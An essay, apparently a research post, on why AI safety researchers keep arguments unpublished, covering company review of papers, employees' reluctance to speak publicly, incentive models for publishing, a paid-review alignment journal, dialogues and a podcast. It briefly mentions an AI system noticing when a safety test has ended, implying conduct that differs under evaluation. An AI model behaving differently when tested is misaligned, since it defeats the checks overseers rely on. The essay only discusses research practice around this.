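One critic thought Hatfield-Dodds found public discussion stressful mostly because Anthropic's safety plan was hard to defend. Someone replied that this was more of an insult than a serious explanation. Confidentiality would make writing slow even if the plan were excellent, though a company with a poor plan would presumably get more hostile questions.

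A review process can also delay publication when people lack the time for it. Another forum user noticed that Anthropic had a huge safety team but had published only about five safety papers that year. Someone had heard that the company lacked people with enough background knowledge and discretion to check work that was probably fine to release. Another person guessed that researchers might be skipping a burdensome review because they had other things to do. One commenter, asked in effect whether the company was holding work back to win the race, gave a 17 percent chance that this would seem pretty clear in four years. The estimate was low partly because the commenter thought the evidence would probably still be murky.

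Someone who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, especially at OpenAI. In hindsight, they thought there was often nothing concrete worth fearing. At one point they were roughly indifferent about leaving OpenAI but still feared they would annoy people enough to get fired.

*Safety researchers should take public stance* (Bagiński and Buteau, 2025) includes an anonymised dialogue that Buteau based on many private talks with friends at AI companies. The friend first refuses to call publicly for an international agreement because he would lose face with his colleagues, then says he might lose his job. Buteau was arguing for one side, so the dialogue isn't neutral evidence, but it shows how a person can move from one reason to another without being sure which matters more.

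### Internal memos or public statements

Bagiński and Buteau wanted safety researchers at AI companies to say publicly that they would prefer a ban on dangerous AI to the current race, if they believed this. They also wanted researchers with some influence to press their employers to allow such statements without retaliation, and to say publicly if their efforts failed. They argued that nobody can coordinate on a ban without knowing that others would support it.

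Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed. He didn't think a ban was politically realistic, and he expected a public statement from him to either go unnoticed or annoy people at the company and reduce his influence there. He recommended that someone who wanted to change a company's culture write an internal memo and share it widely, or post the most convincing examples of alarming AI behaviour in popular internal channels. Most safety researchers have no public profile, so colleagues who build more capable systems don't keep track of what they say publicly, but those colleagues would notice a comment in a company-wide channel. Nanda still thought changing the culture would be extremely hard, and that a clumsy attempt could do harm.

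Nate Soares of MIRI agreed that for little-known researchers, honestly and courageously trying to change their employer's culture was probably even better than making a public statement. He was more worried about researchers who also gave interviews. If they talked cheerfully about their technical work and never mentioned that they would rather the race stopped, listeners would think that scientists had the situation under control. He said several elected officials had remarked to him that AI companies were not calling for the race to stop.

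They also disagreed about whether a few employees speaking out would matter. Nanda would have been shocked if more than 50 of a company's thousands of employees called for a halt, and doubted that a handful would make a difference when famous scientists had already spoken. Soares thought that even 12 respected people at one company would make the view easier for others to express.

Outsiders can't judge a memo's arguments, just as they can't judge MIRI's unpublished research, and they may not even know the memo exists. One critic of Anthropic had a similar problem in the discussion of *Asks for Anthropic*. When the critic objected to the company's decisions, people had replied several times that the decisions wouldn't seem so bad to someone who knew what was happening behind the scenes. Nobody could say what that was. The critic accepted that the information might be reassuring, but had no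 way of finding out.

Nanda partly accepted the objection. He thought people should assume that anyone who represents a large company in public isn't fully speaking their mind, and said that viewers of a recent podcast interview with him might draw some wrong conclusions. He explained that communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast, and that a researcher who causes trouble may not get permission to do another. Listeners who discount what he says can avoid being too reassured, but they still don't know what he left out.

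Neither side had much evidence about what changes minds. The former OpenAI and DeepMind employee argued that quiet influence in Washington had achieved little until ChatGPT changed what people there were willing to discuss. Someone replied that ChatGPT was a public demonstration of what AI could do, so the example is weak evidence about whether brave statements work. Nanda's advice is plausible for a researcher trying to influence a decision by colleagues who already know the background.

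Nanda also warned readers not to treat silence as proof of corruption, since a quiet researcher may disagree with the statement others want. Bagiński and Buteau had proposed praising company researchers who spoke out and being deeply sceptical of the motives of those who didn't. If that became the custom, some people would probably exaggerate their views to avoid suspicion, as one commenter feared, which would make their statements less informative.

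### How companies review what staff write

Most of the recent evidence about company review comes from current and former staff talking to journalists. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the report cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that the rules embargoed certain papers for six months and required several approvals.

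The scientists also said DeepMind had held back work showing its own models performing worse and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The second claim is harder to explain by competition alone, because a company that only wanted an advantage might be glad to publish its rival's faults. DeepMind may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel. All three articles retell the same Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence, and that report concerns AI research in general. It doesn't contradict what Shah wrote two years earlier, because the rules had since become stricter and he was discussing his views on risk, not papers.

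A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff went through papers and blog posts looking for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. He said this affected which projects people took on, because nobody wants to spend months on something they may not be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also said claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

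If both accounts are accurate, counting rejected papers would greatly understate the effect of review. Suppose staff have ideas for ten papers on the downsides of AI and ten on its benefits, and reviewers would clear four of the first group and eight of the second. Researchers who can guess the outcome write only those 12. The reviewers then reject nothing, and the company can truthfully say it has never blocked a paper, but twice as many papers describe benefits as downsides. The researchers who dropped the other eight ideas may remember only that they chose to work on something else.

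Something similar seems to have happened in OpenAI's economic research, though this isn't alignment work. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on publishing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. In an internal farewell message, he wrote that his team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo. The public learned of both documents through WIRED, which heard about the message from anonymous sources and obtained a copy of the memo, as quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

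Other evidence suggests that companies give staff more freedom than these accounts imply. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been relatively well shielded from commercial pressure, though he thought this would probably be harder now. In the comments on *safety researchers should take public stance*, someone working on AI capabilities at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI development "incredibly reckless" and thought a global moratorium of a few decades would be a substantial improvement. They said they regularly expressed such views inside the company with little social penalty, but didn't expect the same to be true elsewhere. Another commenter opposed a ban or pause but supported a colleague who had just criticised the AI race, and wanted employees of OpenAI and other companies to feel free to discuss it.

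In 2022, Anthropic staff told Conjecture that the company was very strict. Anthropic may have relaxed since then, or it may worry less about an employee's forum comment than about a long transcript another AI company plans to publish. The people willing to comment under that post were also probably the ones who felt safest doing so.

Open letters let people state a position with even less writing. One commenter who agreed with Nanda had signed letters supporting limits on dangerous AI, an AI treaty and the proposed Californian AI safety law SB 1047. They had also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but two years later they commented that it had been a bit premature. Their signature showed only support for a pause, so they had to write the comment to explain their doubts about the timing.

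## Journals, dialogues and recordings as tests of the explanations

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers explaining their own silence. Attempts to get more of their arguments published are another source of evidence. If arguments that had been private for years appear when someone rewards authors for writing, or lets them talk instead, then a lack of rewards or the effort of writing probably helped keep them private. But nobody designed these attempts as experiments, and most changed several things at once.

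### The case for writing papers

In a 2023 post, David Krueger recounts researchers' reasons for not publishing in machine learning venues and how he answered them. When they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, he asked about people they didn't know, some of whom might have valuable expertise. They conceded the point but said they didn't know how to write the papers. He suggested that they learn or hire someone, and they said they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger concluded that they lacked an incentive, and that funders should make grants conditional on work that outsiders can read and assess.

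This is Krueger's own stylised summary of several conversations. In it, the researchers give a new reason each time he answers the last one, moving from audience to skill to time and motivation. If he reported them fairly, the first reason wasn't the only thing stopping them.

There is some evidence that forum posts don't reach the people Krueger had in mind. One commenter had shown alignment posts to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed that journals had good reasons for rejecting the work. Others found too little code or mathematics to judge the argument, or even to call it wrong. Researchers also search academic databases such as Google Scholar, which can miss texts posted only on a forum. This could affect a lot of work, since one collection of alignment research contained 2,138 short pieces from the Alignment Forum and only 707 papers from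 arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science.

Krueger also offered a more cynical explanation, that not publishing gives a researcher a "moat" around her work, because anyone who wants to enter the area has to talk to her, and nobody more skilled can easily show that she is wrong. Someone objected that people can just follow a link to the Alignment Forum, while many journals charge for access. That is a good reply about forum posts, but Krueger's point applies much better to private drafts, which have no public link.

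Another critic thought boredom was a likelier motive, because writing in an academic style is frustrating and people may persuade themselves that it is a bigger burden than it really is. Krueger replied that their behaviour protected them from competition, whether or not they intended it, and that more competition would push them to write more clearly.

### Whether the time is worth it

One alignment researcher who drew on neuroscience had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work, and said the decision was an easy one. He thought aiming for machine learning conferences would halve the amount of research and communication with colleagues that some people do, or cut it further if it changed which problems they chose. A blog post takes far less time, and its author can write it for outsiders too.

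He had some evidence that this worked. He wrote posts for neuroscientists and emailed some of them for comments when he discussed their research. He was confident that many more of them knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time on papers. Sometimes, after he had read a peer-reviewed paper closely, its author told him he might be the first to do so apart from close collaborators and referees. A critic replied that he was unusually proactive and had a PhD, whereas early-career researchers without publications find it hard to get taken seriously.

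The critic also thought he was doing the wrong calculation. Most of the benefit of publishing goes to people other than the author, so researchers who weigh only the benefits and drawbacks to themselves will consistently publish too little.

We can put this argument in a simple model. Let b be the author's own benefit from publishing, c her cost, and B the benefit to everyone else. She publishes when b > c, but the field gains whenever b + B > c. The papers that should exist but don't are those for which

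b < c < b + B

Suppose the researcher with the argument about safety tests would need 80 hours to turn her post into a paper. The paper is worth 30 hours of her time to her and 100 to other people. She doesn't write it, and the field misses a net gain of 50 hours. A funder could change her mind with a reward that she values at more than 50 hours. So would an assistant who saved her more than 50 hours, though the assistant's time must also be subtracted from the gain.

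The model leaves out what she would otherwise do with the time. If 80 hours of research would produce results worth 60 hours to other people, writing the paper leaves the field 10 hours worse off. This is roughly the neuroscience researcher's objection. Calling publication a public good doesn't answer it, because research is a public good too. The two sides have to compare the paper with the work it displaces.

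It also leaves out readers' time and spillover harm. If 200 people each spend 15 minutes on the paper before deciding it isn't relevant to them, they lose 50 hours, which cancels the original gain. A 1 percent chance that the paper helps someone build a dangerous system would also cancel it, if the harm were equivalent to losing 5,000 hours.

Krueger's proposal to attach conditions to funding has a related problem. Suppose a funder's reward is worth 60 hours to our researcher, and she has another paper worth only 20 hours to other people, with the same b and c as before. She now writes it, because 30 + 60 is more than 80, although it leaves the field 30 hours worse off. The neuroscience researcher worried about this too, because he thought people already had too much incentive to produce visible signs of progress, which get them grants and jobs, rather than actual progress. Academics complain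 that colleagues chase fashionable topics and split one result into several papers for the same reason.

The critic agreed about the signs, but pointed out that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when a reviewer would quickly show that their work has already been done or is badly thought out. If so, part of the benefit of writing a paper is that the author learns about these problems.

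Both of them liked preprints as a compromise. A preprint is easy to cite and saves its author months of answering reviewers, though she also misses their comments. There was some disagreement about how much work a preprint takes. Someone who had written an earlier post on the subject thought that a post that already looked like a paper could sometimes be submitted in less than an hour. Another participant had the impression that arXiv's moderators didn't want most forum posts, and that a suitable text would usually need more than 100 hours of research behind it. The critic had rewritten and greatly expanded two forum projects into preprints, and thought it was clearly worthwhile.

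A couple of people suggested that someone else could convert the best posts into papers, and would presumably get faster with practice. This would be a good test of whether lack of time is what stops authors, because it removes most of their work without changing the argument or hiding their names. If authors still refused, there would have to be another reason.

Opinions seem to have shifted towards Krueger's since then. The critic later saw significant movement towards clearer writing and academic publication over the previous two years. Another participant, who had defended the researchers' sincerity, also came to think more of them should make their work publishable, explaining that the plan had always been to do the research first and communicate it when the time was right, but "now we are out of time so the time is right".

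### A journal for alignment

When the founders of the Alignment Forum officially launched the site on 29 October 2018, the date given in the EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal instead. They thought an online forum could now provide much faster and more comprehensive peer review. Someone who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong agreed, adding that experts discuss journal articles in private, whereas forum readers discuss posts in the comments.

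In 2026 Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal for alignment research. The editors acknowledged that forums are extremely fast and that a few papers there get deep scrutiny. But less popular work often gets no expert review, and universities don't reward experts for providing it. The editors wanted to combine a forum's speed with a good journal's thoroughness, and their most unusual idea was to pay reviewers.

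They had already tried this with the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. Their suggested starting rates for the journal were higher and depended on a paper's length.

| | ODYSSEY | Suggested rate for the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard review | $200 | $100, plus $20 per page |
| Excellent review | $400 | Twice the standard rate |
| Bonus for speed | None | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
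| Writing a public summary | $100 | $300 |

A standard review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, submitted two weeks early by the reviewer who also wrote the summary, would earn $1,500. The editors thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper, or 1.5 to 6 percent of what they estimated a typical American research paper costs to produce.

The trial doesn't tell us much about whether payment works. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but replied more slowly after the conference. This could mean that the editors should also pay for the later discussion, or that the conference deadline had motivated people more than the money. When the editors described the trial, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme. Some people can't accept payment, including most staff of the UK's AI Security Institute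 and many foreign students on American visas. The editors intended to let them direct the money to a charity, but admitted that this was a much weaker incentive.

The summary could make public some of the criticism that authors now receive on private drafts. It appears with the accepted paper and describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. In one example from ODYSSEY, Daniel Herrmann reviewed a paper by Abram Demski on when an agent would trust its own way of making decisions and choose not to modify it. Herrmann warned readers, before they reached the proofs, that the theorems relied on strong assumptions and that Demski had built the framework to prove results about one decision theory, which limited its use for judging between theories.

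The summary only partly solves the problem Wei Dai noticed in Google Docs. The editors keep the discussion between authors and reviewers confidential because they think public review makes people less honest and more combative. An author who can't accept the summary's wording can withdraw the paper, and then neither the paper nor the summary appears. Reviewers may publish an adapted version of their own comments, but that takes extra work, which is also why people rarely repost comments from private drafts.

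### What the journal can test

The Alignment Journal only accepts submissions that are already on a preprint server, except for types of paper that the servers don't take. Nearly all its papers will therefore be public before the editors see them. This means we can't learn whether the journal gets researchers to share arguments they would otherwise have kept unwritten or private by counting the papers it accepts. We would have to know which authors wrote their preprints because they hoped to publish there.

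The journal also excludes many of the arguments that researchers leave unwritten. The editors want claims that would still matter without any particular model or dataset, such as a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They reject agendas and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and they probably won't review work on governance for now. Much of what Euan McLean heard in his interviews, such as opinions about regulation or a pause, wouldn't qualify. When a commenter on the announcement asked about very speculative philosophy, one of the organisers replied that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new journal, though there would be no point in starting one that excluded the work that mattered.

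On the other hand, the editors want more negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain the failure. Researchers have little reason to write these up for a forum, though a write-up can save others from repeating the failed work. MIRI's unsuccessful search for an alternative to gradient descent might have suited such a journal, if MIRI had been willing to release the details.

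The main reward for authors is recognition. Papers get the identifiers that universities expect, and the editors plan awards for the best ones. This addresses the complaint that a long forum post counts for nothing on a CV. The journal will attract authors this way only if other people respect it, which may take years. Authors also have to give up publishing the same work elsewhere, so the first ones risk their work on a journal without a reputation.

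The journal could discourage people who fear criticism, because its editors announce the papers under review so that researchers can volunteer to review them, and outsiders can then work out which papers weren't accepted. The editors recognised that this might put authors off, but said feedback on the idea had been more positive than negative. The people most worried about a public rejection may not have given any feedback.

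The organisers had hoped to take their first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They began by inviting selected papers, and on 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit. That day the journal's website listed four papers under review, with three of their nine reviewer places filled. The senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, whose work MIRI used to support, and Jan Kulveit, who had called LessWrong an unfavourable environment for some of his research. Paul Christiano is one of the advisers.

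It is too early to say whether the journal is working. If it attracts many new papers, the rewards may not be the only reason, since authors will also get expert readers and a confidential discussion. The editors could learn more about reviewers, because they plan to adjust the payments and measure what happens. For example, they could offer the speed bonus on a random half of the papers and compare review times.

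In the model, raising an author's benefit by 20 hours has the same effect on her decision as reducing her cost by 20 hours. If she publishes after either change, we know that she had been fairly close to publishing, but not that the thing we changed was her main obstacle. If she doesn't publish, it may still have been an obstacle, and 20 hours wasn't enough to change her decision.

### Dialogues, draft events and residencies

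Other attempts aimed to reduce the effort of writing. In 2023 LessWrong added a dialogue feature, which lets two or more people write messages to each other and publish the exchange as a post. Unlike the participants in MIRI's published chats, they don't need an outside organiser to tidy the transcript. LessWrong also tried a matching system, in which users privately marked people they would like to talk to, and the site told them only if the interest was mutual. A newcomer could express interest in talking to a well-known researcher without the embarrassment of being refused.

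A dialogue saves effort much as Rohin Shah's private chat does, since each person only has to answer objections the other raises. But it also gives the author a partner who has agreed to take her seriously, which may make her less nervous about being misunderstood. If she publishes a dialogue after years of failing to write an essay, we can't tell whether the saved hours or the friendlier tone enabled her to do it.

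To separate these explanations, someone could ask researchers to hold a dialogue in private and decide afterwards whether to publish it. By then they have done most of the work, so if they still keep it to themselves, effort can't be the main reason. They might fear criticism, worry about an infohazard, or be satisfied with what they learned from each other. Conjecture's discussions came close to this test, and showed that an employer can keep a finished transcript private.

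The EA Forum's Draft Amnesty events, which began in 2022, mainly lower the standard expected of a post. For a limited time, the forum encourages users to publish unfinished drafts, labelled so that readers don't expect polished text. JJ Hepburn felt he would have to spend ten times as long on his short drafts to make them publishable. He could use such an event to post them as they were.

If high standards keep drafts private, we should see a burst of posts during the event, many of them from authors with a backlog. But labelling a post as rough also protects its author from criticism, because attacking an argument looks unreasonable when its author has already called it rough. Asking authors when they wrote their drafts would help a little. A draft that had been nearly finished for two years suggests that its author worried about its quality or its reception, while one written that week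 may only show that its author enjoys taking part in events.

Inkhaven, a writing residency in Berkeley, went much further. During its first session, in November 2025, participants had to publish a post every day for 30 days or leave. The programme set aside a month for writing, surrounded participants with other writers, and penalised them for not publishing. The daily deadline also forced them to lower their standards, because they couldn't spend a week polishing each post.

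If someone who usually publishes twice a year writes 30 posts in a month, she was evidently able to write more than she did before. But we can't say which part of the programme made the difference. People who sign up for a month of daily publishing are probably less afraid of it than those who stay away, and most researchers can't leave their jobs for that long. The residency was also for bloggers in general, not alignment researchers in particular. A better test would be for a group of alignment researchers to attend with a list of their unwritten arguments, especially if they had marked beforehand which ones they considered too dangerous to publish.

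### Four hours of talk and five months of editing

A recording requires even less preparation than a dialogue. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation lasting almost four hours. They answered submitted questions and talked about their work, their organisation's history and AI more generally. Shlegeris thought many of the topics were interesting and underdiscussed, and he was glad to have a public record of the history. They would decide whether to make another based on how useful people found it.

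The recording came out five months late because Shlegeris was slow to get it edited. They had used three cameras and wanted the video to cut to whoever was speaking. Shlegeris didn't want to pay an editor or edit four hours of video himself, so he wrote editing software with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

They first used a transcription service to produce a text showing who said each line and when. The software gave every line a label, so Shlegeris could rearrange the conversation by copying and pasting lines of text, and it then assembled the matching pieces of video. Claude struggled with the underlying video program, partly because it couldn't easily check its own work. The files were so large that Shlegeris edited them on a powerful desktop computer that he controlled remotely. He and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, edited the introduction by hand in an ordinary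 video editor.

Much of the work in those five months was for the video, and some came from Shlegeris's decision to build a tool instead of using an existing one. He and Greenblatt could have released the transcript alone much sooner. Researchers who want to save time should probably start with text or plain audio, and add video only if they expect it to reach many more people.

The recording is some evidence for the time explanation. It made public a long discussion of neglected topics, including material that the participants apparently hadn't got round to writing up. But both men already wrote in public, and each was talking to a colleague he knew well, so this doesn't show that a recording would persuade a more anxious researcher to speak.

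### Machine-written text

Redwood also used AI to edit the transcript for clarity, and then spot-checked it. The raw version is full of repeated words and fillers that make it tiring to read, and removing them by hand from four hours of conversation would take many hours. But a model may drop a hedge or slightly change a claim, and a spot check will miss some of those changes. Readers who want to quote a sentence can still check it against the recording.

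A text that a model has drafted from scratch is harder to check, because there is no recording to compare it with. LessWrong's 2025 policy, since revised, asked authors who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. At that rate, a 2,000-word post required at least 40 minutes of the author's attention. If each reader takes eight minutes, 100 readers will spend more than 13 hours on it, so it makes sense to ask the author to check it first.

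The effort of reading, which the simple model left out, becomes important here. When writing is slow, an author has some reason to ask whether an argument is worth the trouble. If an AI model cuts her writing time to a few minutes, she may publish a good argument she would otherwise have kept to herself, but other people can publish weak ones just as easily. Readers then have more to sort through and can no longer infer from a polished style that the author worked hard. They may rely even more on names they recognise, which would hurt newcomers.

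The Alignment Journal allows authors and reviewers to make full use of language models, as long as they take responsibility for the result. The editors thought a ban would be hard to enforce and preferred to adapt. They considered giving reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, which costs $30 to $50 per paper and takes about half an hour. Reviewers would probably see it only after submitting their own reports, so it wouldn't anchor their opinions. In a later discussion of AI tools, the journal suggested that papers may look different once people use models to write and read them, which would also change what reviewers should do.

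The editors didn't expect bad machine-written submissions to overwhelm them immediately, but thought the problem could grow. One commenter suggested that authors stake some money, which they would lose if a reviewer rejected the paper as slop. This would make careless submissions costly again without charging careful authors much. MacKinlay and Riedel's team liked the idea but worried about how university bureaucracies would react. They also cited *Quantum*, a physics journal that waives its fee for almost anyone who asks. It apparently hasn't had this problem, because its editors reject unsuitable papers before sending them to reviewers.

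A model can also interfere with what an author learns from writing. Suppose the researcher with the argument about safety tests gives a model her rough notes and asks for a post. The notes don't explain how an AI system would know that a test had ended, but the model may add a plausible sentence about it, and she may not notice the gap that a colleague found in her Google Doc. She would do better to ask the model for objections first and write the answers herself, though this would save her less time.
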